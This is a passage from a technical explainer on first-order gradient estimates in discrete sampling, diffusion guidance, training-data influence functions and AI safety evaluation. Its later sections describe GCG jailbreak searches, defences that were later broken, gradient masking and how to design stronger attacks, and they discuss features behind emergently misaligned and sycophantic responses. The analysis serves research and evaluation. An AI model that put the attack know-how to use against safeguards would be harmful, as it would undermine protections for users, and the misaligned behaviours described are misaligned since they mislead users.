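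A poor estimate therefore makes the sampler slower without biasing the results. Grathwohl and colleagues prove a limit on the slowdown compared with a sampler that knows every exact effect. By one standard measure, the gradient version is at least $c$ times as efficient per step, where

$$c = e^{-\frac12 L D^2},$$

$L$ is the largest curvature and $D$ is the length of the longest proposed step. The exponent is the error bound from the Taylor expansion. For a simple physical model of magnets on a grid, $c$ is 0.67, a small loss in exchange for not having to test every swap exactly. For the toy vocabulary the bound was 26, so $c$ is about five in a trillion and the guarantee is practically useless, although the sampler may perform far better than guaranteed.

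*Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces* (2022) points out that this sampler is also slow, because it changes one position at a time, and that its linear estimate leaves out interactions between positions.

Language models turned out to be a hard case. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, found that when the first-order estimate chose among all the word embeddings, the sampler rejected almost every proposal. They blame the estimate's very large errors over such distances. Like Faster-GCG, they penalise distance, so that the sampler mostly proposes nearby tokens:

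$$q(x'\mid x) \propto \exp\left(\nabla f(x)^\top (x'-x) - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\lVert x'-x\rVert_p^p\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how far the sampler can reach, and $p$ sets how distance is measured. Shrinking $\alpha$ makes the estimates more reliable, which could remove the need for the acceptance step, but the sampler then hardly moves because no tokens are close by. For a similar sampler without the acceptance step, Du and colleagues prove that when $f$ is quadratic, the distribution is correct in the limit of small $\alpha$, but the time needed grows exponentially as $\alpha$ shrinks.

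They tested their samplers by having GPT-2 write restaurant reviews about a given type of food. An earlier method, MuCoLa, also follows the gradient but has no acceptance step. Each method wrote 140 reviews, and a separate classifier judged whether they were on topic:

| Method | On topic | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 12% | 5.1 |
| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 |
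| Sampler with distance penalty and acceptance step | 96% | 6.8 |
| The same, switching to single-token changes later | 99% | 5.2 |

The corrected samplers did much better on both measures. The acceptance step may not explain the whole gap, because MuCoLa also proposes changes differently, by moving through the embedding space and jumping to the nearest word. But in a toy model where Du and colleagues could calculate the correct distribution, MuCoLa settled on the wrong one at every step size they chose.

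### Guiding discrete diffusion models

A discrete diffusion model starts from random or masked tokens and replaces them over many small steps until it has a finished sequence. To steer it, a developer trains a separate predictor of some property $y$, then makes changes that favour the property more frequent. If $R(x \to x')$ is the normal rate of changing $x$ to $x'$, the guided rate is

$$\left[\frac{p(y\mid x')}{p(y\mid x)}\right]^{\gamma} R(x \to x'),$$

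where $\gamma$ is the guidance strength. Computing the ratio exactly takes one run of the predictor for every possible single change. For a DNA sequence of 500 letters, that is about 1,500 runs at each step. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) is one of several works that replace the logarithm of the ratio with its first-order estimate, which takes one forward and one backward pass.

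Gradient steering usually has no acceptance step, so errors in the estimate go straight into the output. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) calls the Taylor expansion technically invalid in discrete spaces. That seems too strong, since the predictor is a neural network that accepts continuous inputs and has a gradient. The estimate can still be inaccurate because, as with any token swap, the steps can't be made shorter.

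In practice the estimate has done well. Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, compared it with exact guidance on three tasks:

- **Small molecules.** The aim was a given number of rings or a given tendency to dissolve in fat. Exact guidance came as close to the target as the estimate, or closer.
- **DNA.** The aim was sequences that are active in a chosen cell type. The two did about equally well at strengths from 1 to 20.
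- **Proteins.** The aim was a stable protein with a given shape. Exact guidance was the best method or tied with the best for seven of eight proteins, and the estimate did better on the eighth.

Software can count a molecule's rings exactly, but other models scored the DNA and proteins, so those results are predictions. Nisonoff and colleagues suspect that exact guidance did worse on one protein because the predictor was wrong there, so following it more closely didn't help.

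The DNA result is the most informative about strength, because $\gamma$ multiplies any error in the estimated logarithm. An error of 0.3 makes a rate 1.35 times too high at a strength of 1, but about 400 times too high at a strength of 20. The estimate did about as well as exact guidance, which suggests that its errors were small on this task or had little influence on which letters the model chose. However, DNA has only four letters, and Nisonoff and colleagues leave text generation to future work.

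Strong guidance can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the linear estimate. For molecules, Nisonoff and colleagues stopped at a strength of 2 because higher values produced more strings that didn't describe a possible molecule. In *Discrete Guidance Matching*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tested guidance with exactly computed ratios on a grid of 33 by 33 points, where they knew the correct distribution. The result was close to that distribution at a strength of 3 but visibly wrong at 10 and 20. The formula averages the probabilities and then raises the average to the power $\gamma$, the guidance strength. It should raise each probability to that power before averaging, which gives the same result only when the strength is 1.

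Wan and colleagues correct the formula and train a second network that computes, in one forward pass, the values the formula needs for every possible change. They argue that first-order estimates are unsuitable for discrete data, but the grid experiment didn't test any. Their guidance avoids the error of a first-order estimate but is exact only if the second network has learned the right values.

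## Influence estimates for training examples

Influence functions estimate how a model would differ if its developers had changed the training data, for example by leaving out one document. Every method so far changes what an already trained model processes. Someone who finds a model giving a strange answer can use influence functions to look for the training examples behind it. An exact check requires retraining the model, so people can't check every example in a corpus of millions and usually rely on the estimates alone.

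### Deriving the estimate

Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. To find out what one example $z$ contributes, add its loss again with a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ nothing changes. With $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which is the same as removing it. All slopes are zero at a minimum, so

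$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ shows how fast the parameters move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. Its inverse appears because an example moves the parameters further in directions where the loss is flat and the other examples resist less. The chain rule turns this movement into a change in the loss on a query $q$, the text whose origin we want to explain. Taking the full step of $-1/n$ gives

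$$L(q,\theta_{\text{without } z}) - L(q,\theta^*) \approx \frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive value means that removing the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example helped. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation in full and drops the constant $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Removing a training example is a finite step, like swapping a token, and the derivative gives only the rate of change at the start of that step. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its loss on a training number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$. Training on several numbers sets $\theta$ to their average. For the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2, and removing the 8 lowers it to 0, a change of −2. The gradient at the 8 is 2 − 8 = −6, the curvature is 1, and there are four examples, so the estimated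 change is −6/4 = −1.5. This understates the change because the formula uses the original curvature, but removing the 8 reduces the curvature from 1 to ¾.

With 1,000 numbers instead of four, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. This shrinking error is an advantage over token swaps, where the distance between two embeddings doesn't shrink as the vocabulary grows. Researchers can also train a model with an example at half weight, which has no equivalent for tokens.

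### Assumptions and approximations

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the curvature there is positive in every direction, and that the change is small. The first two assumptions usually fail for neural networks, because developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The estimate divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so a curvature of 0.001 makes the gradient 1,000 times larger in that direction, and a negative curvature reverses its sign.

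The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. With a damping of 0.1, the gradient in a direction with curvature 0.001 is multiplied by about 10 instead of 1,000. But the estimate then describes a different change, in which the loss includes a penalty for moving the parameters away from their current values.

The Hessian is also far too big to compute. A small GPT-2 model has about 125 million parameters, so its Hessian has nearly 16 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways around this:

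- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly.
- **TrackStar** replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records which directions are common among the gradients of the training examples and queries.
- **K-FAC** approximates the curvature of each layer from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A refinement, EK-FAC, takes another pass over the data.

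These shortcuts introduce errors before the linear approximation is used. In token search, by contrast, the gradient is normally exact and the long step causes the error.

### What the estimate approximates in a deep network

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017. Their estimates closely match the results of retraining for simple models such as regularised logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum. The match is often poor in deep networks, which is why Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence functions fragile.

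Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts again from scratch, but the estimate describes small movements around the trained parameters.
- **Damping.** The penalty keeps the parameters close to where they were.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original training stopped early, training further would change the model even with no example removed.
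- **Linear approximation.** The estimate extends a slope over a finite step.
- **Numerical error.** Software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

On tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the starting point, damping and unfinished training caused most of the disagreement. Errors from the linear approximation and numerical computation were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

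The effect of removing a training example can depend on where retraining starts. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and two training examples with losses $(a + b - 2)^2$ and $(a - 2)^2$. Training on both gives $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, where both losses are zero. If the second example is removed and training continues from there, the parameters don't change, because the remaining loss is already zero. But if training starts again from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), so $a$ falls from 2 to 1. As with saturation, the gradient doesn't reflect this effect. The model trained on both examples fits the removed one perfectly, so that example's gradient is zero, and so is its estimated influence on any query.

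Bae and colleagues argue that influence estimates accurately approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's other predictions close to what they are now. In their experiments, the estimates matched this quantity well even where they failed to match the effect of retraining without the example.

They consider the new quantity good enough for finding mislabelled or otherwise influential examples, and that seems right, since a person can inspect the examples it ranks highly. But the quantity doesn't show whether a model would have learned a behaviour without a certain document. In the two-parameter model, $a$ is 2 rather than 1 only because of the second example, and the estimate doesn't reflect this at all.

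### Finding the harmful examples in a fine-tuned chatbot

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chatbots on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture. The harmful examples clearly caused the change, so a good influence score should rank them highly for a harmful response. For Llama-2, the top-ranked example was harmful this often:

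| Method | 50% of data harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| Gradient similarity | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| Activation similarity | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

LiSSA and DataInf both approximate the inverse curvature. Activation similarity selects the training example whose internal activations most resemble the query's, without estimating any effect of training.

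With 8% harmful data, gradient similarity and LiSSA did far worse than a random choice, so random errors in the scores can't be the whole explanation. One possible cause is that the score grows with the length of the training example's gradient, so a few harmless examples with very long gradients could rank first for almost every query. On Mistral, with the same proportion of harmful data, the three gradient methods found a harmful example 10% to 21% of the time, slightly better than chance.

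The results also varied a lot between tasks. For arithmetic problems, the gradient methods' top-ranked example was the same type of problem as the query 94% to 99% of the time. For ten types of sentence transformation, the top-ranked example matched the query's type only 14% to 54% of the time with gradient methods, compared with 100% for activation similarity.

Li, Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations: errors in approximating the inverse curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and, most fundamentally in their view, a weak link between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. But the influence formula multiplies the parameter changes by the gradient of the query loss, so it doesn't measure parameter changes alone. The third objection is stronger if it means that the loss on one fixed response is a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves.

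Treating the harmful examples as the correct answer is also a problem. If 20 similar examples each teach a model to comply, the exact effect of removing any one of them may be tiny, even though the 20 together changed the model greatly. Activation similarity doesn't have this problem, because an example can resemble the query no matter how many others do. Its high scores show that it finds related examples well, which may be all a developer needs, but not that it can predict the effect of removing them.

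### Removing a grammatical rule or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more careful test in November 2026, using retraining to establish where a model had learned something:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and split the training text into sentences with the property and sentences without it.
2. They trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property.
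3. They kept the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. They ranked training sentences by their influence on each of those queries and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

The study used GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar queries came in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Other pairs tested quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), words like "anymore" that need a negative context, and the word order of certain questions.

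For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the results were:

| Construction | Accuracy, all text | Accuracy, filtered text | Top-ten precision: gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few…" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "…not…anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "himself", "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 12% | 20% | 30% |

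The better curvature approximation did best on every construction, which supports the idea that errors in $H$ matter. But precision was highest for the "there" construction, where retraining without the sentences lowered accuracy least. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some of them and that the construction is easy to learn anyway.

The percentages aren't directly comparable across constructions either. A random ranking's precision would equal the construction's share of the sampled text, and some constructions are much more common than others.

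Facts were harder. The researchers tested relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland and removed every training sentence that mentioned both names. If one of the names was not very common, they also removed sentences that mentioned it alone. Accuracy on facts that the text supported fell by only 3.7 percentage points, and by 3.2 points for a second model trained on Wikipedia. This left 52 facts that the first model had learned and its filtered counterpart hadn't, and 261 for the Wikipedia model. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names for the first model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model.

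Removing the training sentences about one fact sometimes helped the model with another. For example, a model trained without "Warsaw" in the text could correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic where the model trained on all the text had been wrong. An influence score can be negative, so in principle it could capture such harm from a single sentence. But when sentences interact, their joint effect isn't simply the sum of their scores, and the same is true of several token changes made at once.

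### Keyword matching and indirect evidence

The researchers also tried BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It found sentences with reflexive pronouns with 100% precision, compared with 30% for K-FAC. It equalled the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

The test's design makes the perfect score less impressive. All methods ranked sentences by the score for the correct query minus the score for the incorrect one. For "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", the shared words cancel out, so BM25 in effect searches for sentences containing "himself", which is close to how the researchers had defined the construction. For facts, the same subtraction leaves only the name of the answer, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions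 both France and Paris. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that other comparisons have also given conflicting results on whether BM25 beats gradient methods.

The subtraction requires knowing both the right answer and a suitable wrong one. The influence scores for the correct sentence alone were enough for quantifiers, question word order and facts, but not for reflexives or negative contexts.

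Many of the retrieved sentences without the target construction still seemed relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sentences with a negation but no "anymore" could teach part of the rule. Counting these as failures understates the precision.

For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how a small model guesses, since it can learn that "Paris" is a common answer without learning what Paris is the capital of. The scoring may also contribute. About 22% of the sentences had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length so that examples with very long gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking. They think this gave too much weight to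 a single name in a very short text. The scaled scores also no longer estimate the size of the effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues judged indirect relevance by looking for plausible patterns, and did not retrain without those sentences. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained after removing sentences. For each of 15 grammatical constructions, they removed the most influential sentences that did not contain the construction. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, so the high-scoring sentences did provide useful indirect evidence. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU hours, although the training texts were far smaller than those of Sindlinger and colleagues.

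The precision figures also depend on technical choices. Longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities, so Sindlinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities adjusted for length. This changed which queries counted as learned. K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46% for reflexives and fell from 51% to 28% for negative contexts, where only eight queries remained. The ranking of the three methods did not change. In a smaller check on 16 pairs per construction, curvature-based scores computed a different way had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other versions, but their precision was at most six points below the best.

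All these models are small by current standards, and the evidence on facts is also mixed for larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues, who studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time.

### Random seeds

Retraining is a somewhat unstable standard, because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on the same data usually produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting how removing an example would change the whole distribution of models that training could produce. For instance, an example might make the outcome more variable without changing the average. They also show that influence functions follow from this approach without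 the assumption that the loss has a single minimum.

The estimates also vary between runs. *f-INE* (2025) reports that one training example got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Shuffling the data also changed the scores of two other popular methods, TRAK and TracIn.

A single retraining run can't separate the effect of removing an example from this randomness, so a proper check takes many runs. To measure the effects of removing 50 examples one at a time from a set of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 on the full set and on each reduced set with 50 random seeds each, which took 2,550 training runs. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so some of their queries may have counted as learned from the removed text only by chance.

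### Computing the gradient through training exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the randomness by fixing the seed and the order of the data. They then ask how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which has a definite answer. They also avoid the approximations to the curvature. Their method goes backwards through every training step and uses the chain rule to compute the exact slope of the query loss with respect to each example's weight. If $w$ lists the weights and $f(w)$ is the query loss after training, the estimate is

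$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf 1) + \nabla f(\mathbf 1)^\top (w - \mathbf 1),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ means that every example has its normal weight. Setting some weights to 0 predicts the loss after removing those examples. This is still a first-order estimate, but it no longer assumes that training reached a minimum.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with its predictions. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss well, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude.

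This is strong evidence that the linear approximation isn't the main problem when only a little of the data changes. The earlier estimates failed mostly because they had the wrong slope for the particular training run. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since they weren't designed to predict the result of one particular random seed.

The predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed up to 20% of the data, as expected from curvature. Removing a random 1% may also be an easier test than removing the most influential 1%, because the effects of random examples partly cancel out. The tests did not cover deleting every document on one subject, as a developer might.

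MAGIC suits a few important queries but not thousands, because each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. It also requires the slope to change smoothly with the weights, which doesn't happen in many standard training procedures. Training for a few hundred steps before starting the calculation usually fixes this, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by recovering the slopes for many queries together.

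### Influence of single tokens

A language model's loss on a document is a sum over its tokens, so the influence score also splits into one part per token. If $\ell_t$ is the loss for predicting the token at position $t$, and the document's loss is the sum of these, then

$$\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z) = \sum_t \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_t.$$

Token scores show which parts of a long document matter to a query. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses only the highest token scores in each document because irrelevant or repetitive text can otherwise obscure the useful part.

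Each token's score estimates the effect of no longer training the model to predict that token. This is easy to confuse with the effect of replacing the token, which would also change the losses on every later token in the document, because the token is part of their context. In "Paris is the capital of France", the score for "France" covers learning to predict "France" after the preceding words. The score for "Paris" covers only learning to predict "Paris" at the start of the sentence, even though replacing it with another city's name would make the sentence false.

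*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with statistics from models sampled near the trained one, and computes scores between individual tokens. High scores often linked words with similar meanings or uses, such as countries, years or technical terms. But in small models, much of the influence came from texts sharing the same tokens.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures finite changes rather than extrapolating from a gradient. It makes one copy of the model more likely to produce the query text and another less likely, then compares the probabilities the two copies assign to each training token. This accounts for the model's nonlinearity, but it measures how learning the query affects predictions of the training text, not how learning the training text affects predictions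 of the query. The two effects are closely related to first order, because the product of two gradients is the same in either order, but they can differ when the updates are large.

### Rewriting influential examples

If influence scores are accurate, giving the most helpful examples more weight should strengthen a behaviour, and deleting them should weaken it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using the behaviour of declining to answer unanswerable questions. One training example that scored as helpful pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a response explaining that she is fictional.

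Luo and colleagues chose 2.5% of the fine-tuning data by influence and either deleted those examples or doubled their weight, keeping the data order the same in every run. The effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either, although the linear estimate should have been more accurate for smaller changes.

Replacing the responses in the same examples worked much better. The model declined to answer more often when the new responses declined, and less often when they attempted an answer. The effect was larger than that of rewriting randomly chosen examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they didn't predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

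This doesn't mean the influence formula predicts the effect of rewriting, because a new response has a different gradient from the original. A simpler explanation is that the high-scoring questions resemble the test questions, so teaching the model new answers to them has an unusually large effect. However, Luo and colleagues report that choosing examples for rewriting by influence score worked better than the other selection methods they tried.

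### Choosing replacement tokens in training text

Researchers can also use a gradient to choose individual tokens to replace in a training text. The gradient combines an estimate of how the new token would change what the model learns with an estimate of how that learning would change the model's later performance. In earlier work, Li, Liu and Gao avoided the second estimate by swapping words to try to lower the loss on the edited text itself.

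*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* attempts both in its defence against copying, where the student is the smaller model that outsiders train on the written reasoning. Training the student to the end for every possible swap is out of the question, so the paper's approximation replaces training with a single step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. The estimated rise in the student's test loss from replacing token $a$ with token $b$ is then

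$$-\eta\,(e_b - e_a)^\top\, \nabla^2_{e,\theta} L(\text{trace})\;\nabla_\theta L(\text{test}).$$

The matrix in the middle contains mixed second derivatives, which measure how the student's gradient changes with the token's embedding. The rest of the expression is the HotFlip formula given earlier.

A student with one parameter shows how replacing training with a single step can reverse the sign. Let $\theta$ start at 0, let the training loss on a token with value $x$ be $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, and let the test loss be $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$. Suppose we replace a token with value 1 by one with value 3, and the learning rate is 0.1:

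| How the change is calculated | Change in test loss |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | −0.20 |
| One step of training | −0.16 |
| Training until the student fits the token | +2.00 |

After one step, the new token has moved the student faster towards the right value of 1, so the swap seems to help. With more training, the student goes past 1 and ends at 3. The estimate is quite accurate for a single step but useless for predicting where the student ends up, which is what matters. The students in the real experiments trained for four passes over the data.

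The token-swapping method changed 30 tokens in each reasoning trace. One version used the mixed derivatives, with some random noise added to the parameters. Another version, which took less compute, did not use the test loss and chose swaps that made the trace harder to predict. The paper reports that both versions had little effect on the students. It suggests that 30 changes may be too few, since a related method changed over 100 tokens on average and worked better. That method altered the embeddings in small steps and then chose the nearest tokens.

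Asking another language model to rewrite the trace worked better than any gradient method. An automated search found the most effective instruction, which asked for the reasoning in obscure and highly technical language. On school maths problems, this instruction cut the accuracy of one student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 74.9% to 13.6%. The rewritten traces contained slightly more correct final answers than the originals.

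This experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's accuracy. The rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and could change every word, while the gradient method changed 30 tokens and relied on a stand-in for the real students. The experiment also didn't compare the chosen swaps with 30 random ones. But the gradient method also had no way to correct a bad ranking without a lot of computation, since testing even one swap exactly requires training a student.

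According to Luo and colleagues, the Infusion attack uses influence functions to make gradient-guided edits to training examples and reliably changes the behaviour of image models. Its effects on transformers and language models faded as training continued.

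## Safety claims that rest on gradient estimates

A safety claim can still hold despite a bad gradient estimate if someone tested the claim directly. Testing a claim that a model is vulnerable requires running the model on the attack. Testing whether an internal feature caused bad behaviour requires intervening on that feature, and testing whether a training example caused it requires retraining without the example. Researchers often run these tests, but people can easily conclude more than the results support.

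### Successful and failed attacks

When GCG finds a string that makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request, anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the string and reading the response. Poor gradients may have slowed the search, but they can't make the result false. The remaining doubt is whether the response was graded correctly. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) had GPT-4 judge the responses and then inspected them by hand. They put GPT-4's false positives at around 20% for Claude 2.1 and below 5% for the other models.

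A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because the search tests so few of the possible strings. With a 32,000-token vocabulary there are about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, and a standard GCG run tests about 256,000 of them. If those were a random sample and none worked, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one string in 85,000 works, so up to about $10^{85}$ strings could still work. GCG doesn't sample at random, so its failure is stronger evidence than this if the gradient is informative, and possibly weaker if the gradient leads away from the strings that work.

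Some published defences that held up against GCG later failed against other attacks. SecAlign, a defence against instructions hidden in documents, withstood almost all GCG attacks at first, but Pandya and colleagues later broke it with another method, and GCG itself succeeded some of the time when given a larger budget. R2D2, a chatbot trained to resist GCG, later failed on every request when Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it with an attack that used no gradients.

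### Gradient masking

A guided search can fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer lead towards the inputs that make it misbehave, although those inputs still exist. In the imaginary vocabulary described earlier, adding a sine wave left the loss on every text unchanged but could reverse the sign of the estimates. A defence with that effect could push a useful token off GCG's shortlist. A random search would find the token as easily as before, because it uses only the loss at real tokens.

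Developers can cause masking without intending to. Some defences train a model on the strings that a gradient-guided attack finds. The attack may then succeed less often because the model has learned to refuse despite such strings, or because the gradient no longer leads to the strings that still work. The attack's success rate falls in both cases, so developers can't use it to determine which one happened. The altered BERT classifier described earlier shows that a real text model can have gradients this misleading, since its gradients pointed to the wrong words while its predictions hardly changed.

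Training a model to refuse very confidently doesn't mask the gradient by itself. Suppose the probability of complying is a sigmoid of an internal number $z$, and training has pushed $z$ down to −10. The slope of the probability is then only 0.000045. But GCG usually minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability, whose slope is almost exactly −1, so the gradient still gives the search a usable direction. The logarithm can't undo saturation earlier in the network, for example in an attention head trained to give the attacker's text almost no weight.

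Poor gradients don't prove that a defence is masking them, since guided search sometimes beats random search by only a small margin on models with no special defence. Running both searches on the same model before and after the developers add the defence would give better evidence. If guided search loses its advantage but random search does as well as before, the defence has probably done little more than damage the gradient.

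### What a stronger test would include

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that no single attack works on every model, so testers have to adapt their attacks to the model and defence they are testing. At a minimum, that means including a search that doesn't use gradients and giving it as many exact tests as the gradient-guided search. Testers should also try more than one loss, because the usual loss can be a poor guide even when its gradient is correct.

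If the success rate is still rising at the largest search budget the testers tried, they have found only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. They also need to try many starting strings, because single runs are noisy. A run with a 5% chance of finding a working string will usually fail, but 50 independent runs have a 92% chance of finding at least one. A simple check on the search itself is to run it on a similar model that the testers know is vulnerable, such as the version without the defence. If the search fails there too, its failure on the defended model is very little evidence that the defence works.

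Even a test with all of these can only support a claim about attackers with similar methods and resources. That may be all a developer needs, but it is narrower than the claim that the model is robust.

### Features behind misaligned responses

The same question arises when researchers look inside a model for the cause of bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI uses gradients to search a sparse autoencoder with about two million features. The exact effect of a feature on a response is the change in the response's loss when the feature goes back to its average value. Measuring this takes a forward pass for each feature, so they estimate it. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$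 the gradient of the loss. The estimate is

$$\Delta L_{i,t} \approx -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A positive score means that removing the feature would make the response less likely.

They compute this for a misaligned response and for an acceptable response to the same prompt, and subtract the second score from the first. The prompt's activations are the same in both cases, so the scores differ only because the gradients do. Suppose a feature is 2 above its average, and its gradient is −0.5 for the misaligned response and −0.4 for the acceptable one. The scores are 1.0 and 0.8, and the difference is 0.2. The subtraction removes most of the credit for features that help with any response, such as one for writing in English. It also makes errors matter more, since 15% errors in opposite directions could reverse the sign here. Averaging over many prompts should help,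 unless the errors are similar on all of them.

In one experiment, Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that had been fine-tuned to give false health information and had become misaligned more broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. From 35 pairs of responses, they shortlisted the 100 features with the largest differences. They then steered with each feature, suppressing it in the misaligned model and amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the new responses. Many of the features changed misalignment more than random features typically did.

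They also steered with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models. More of the features shortlisted by gradient worked, and their average effect was larger. They got the same result, using 148 pairs, with a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. One feature ranked first in both experiments. It responds to heated political writing, and amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

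The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can push a model towards bad behaviour. The evidence that the features caused the original responses is weaker. Steering forces a feature up or down while the model writes a new response, whereas the gradient estimate approximates the effect of removing the feature from the prompt while keeping the response fixed. A direct check would set each shortlisted feature to its average throughout the prompt and measure the loss on the original responses. With 100 features and 70 responses, this would take only 7,000 forward passes, but the post doesn't report such a check.

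The experiment also can't show that the shortlist contains the most important features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the feature's current value and its average, as on the flat part of a sigmoid. Such a feature could rank too low to be tested by steering. A developer who suppressed every feature that worked in steering would therefore have a less misaligned model, but couldn't be sure they had found all the important features.

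### How circuit tracing makes attributions linear

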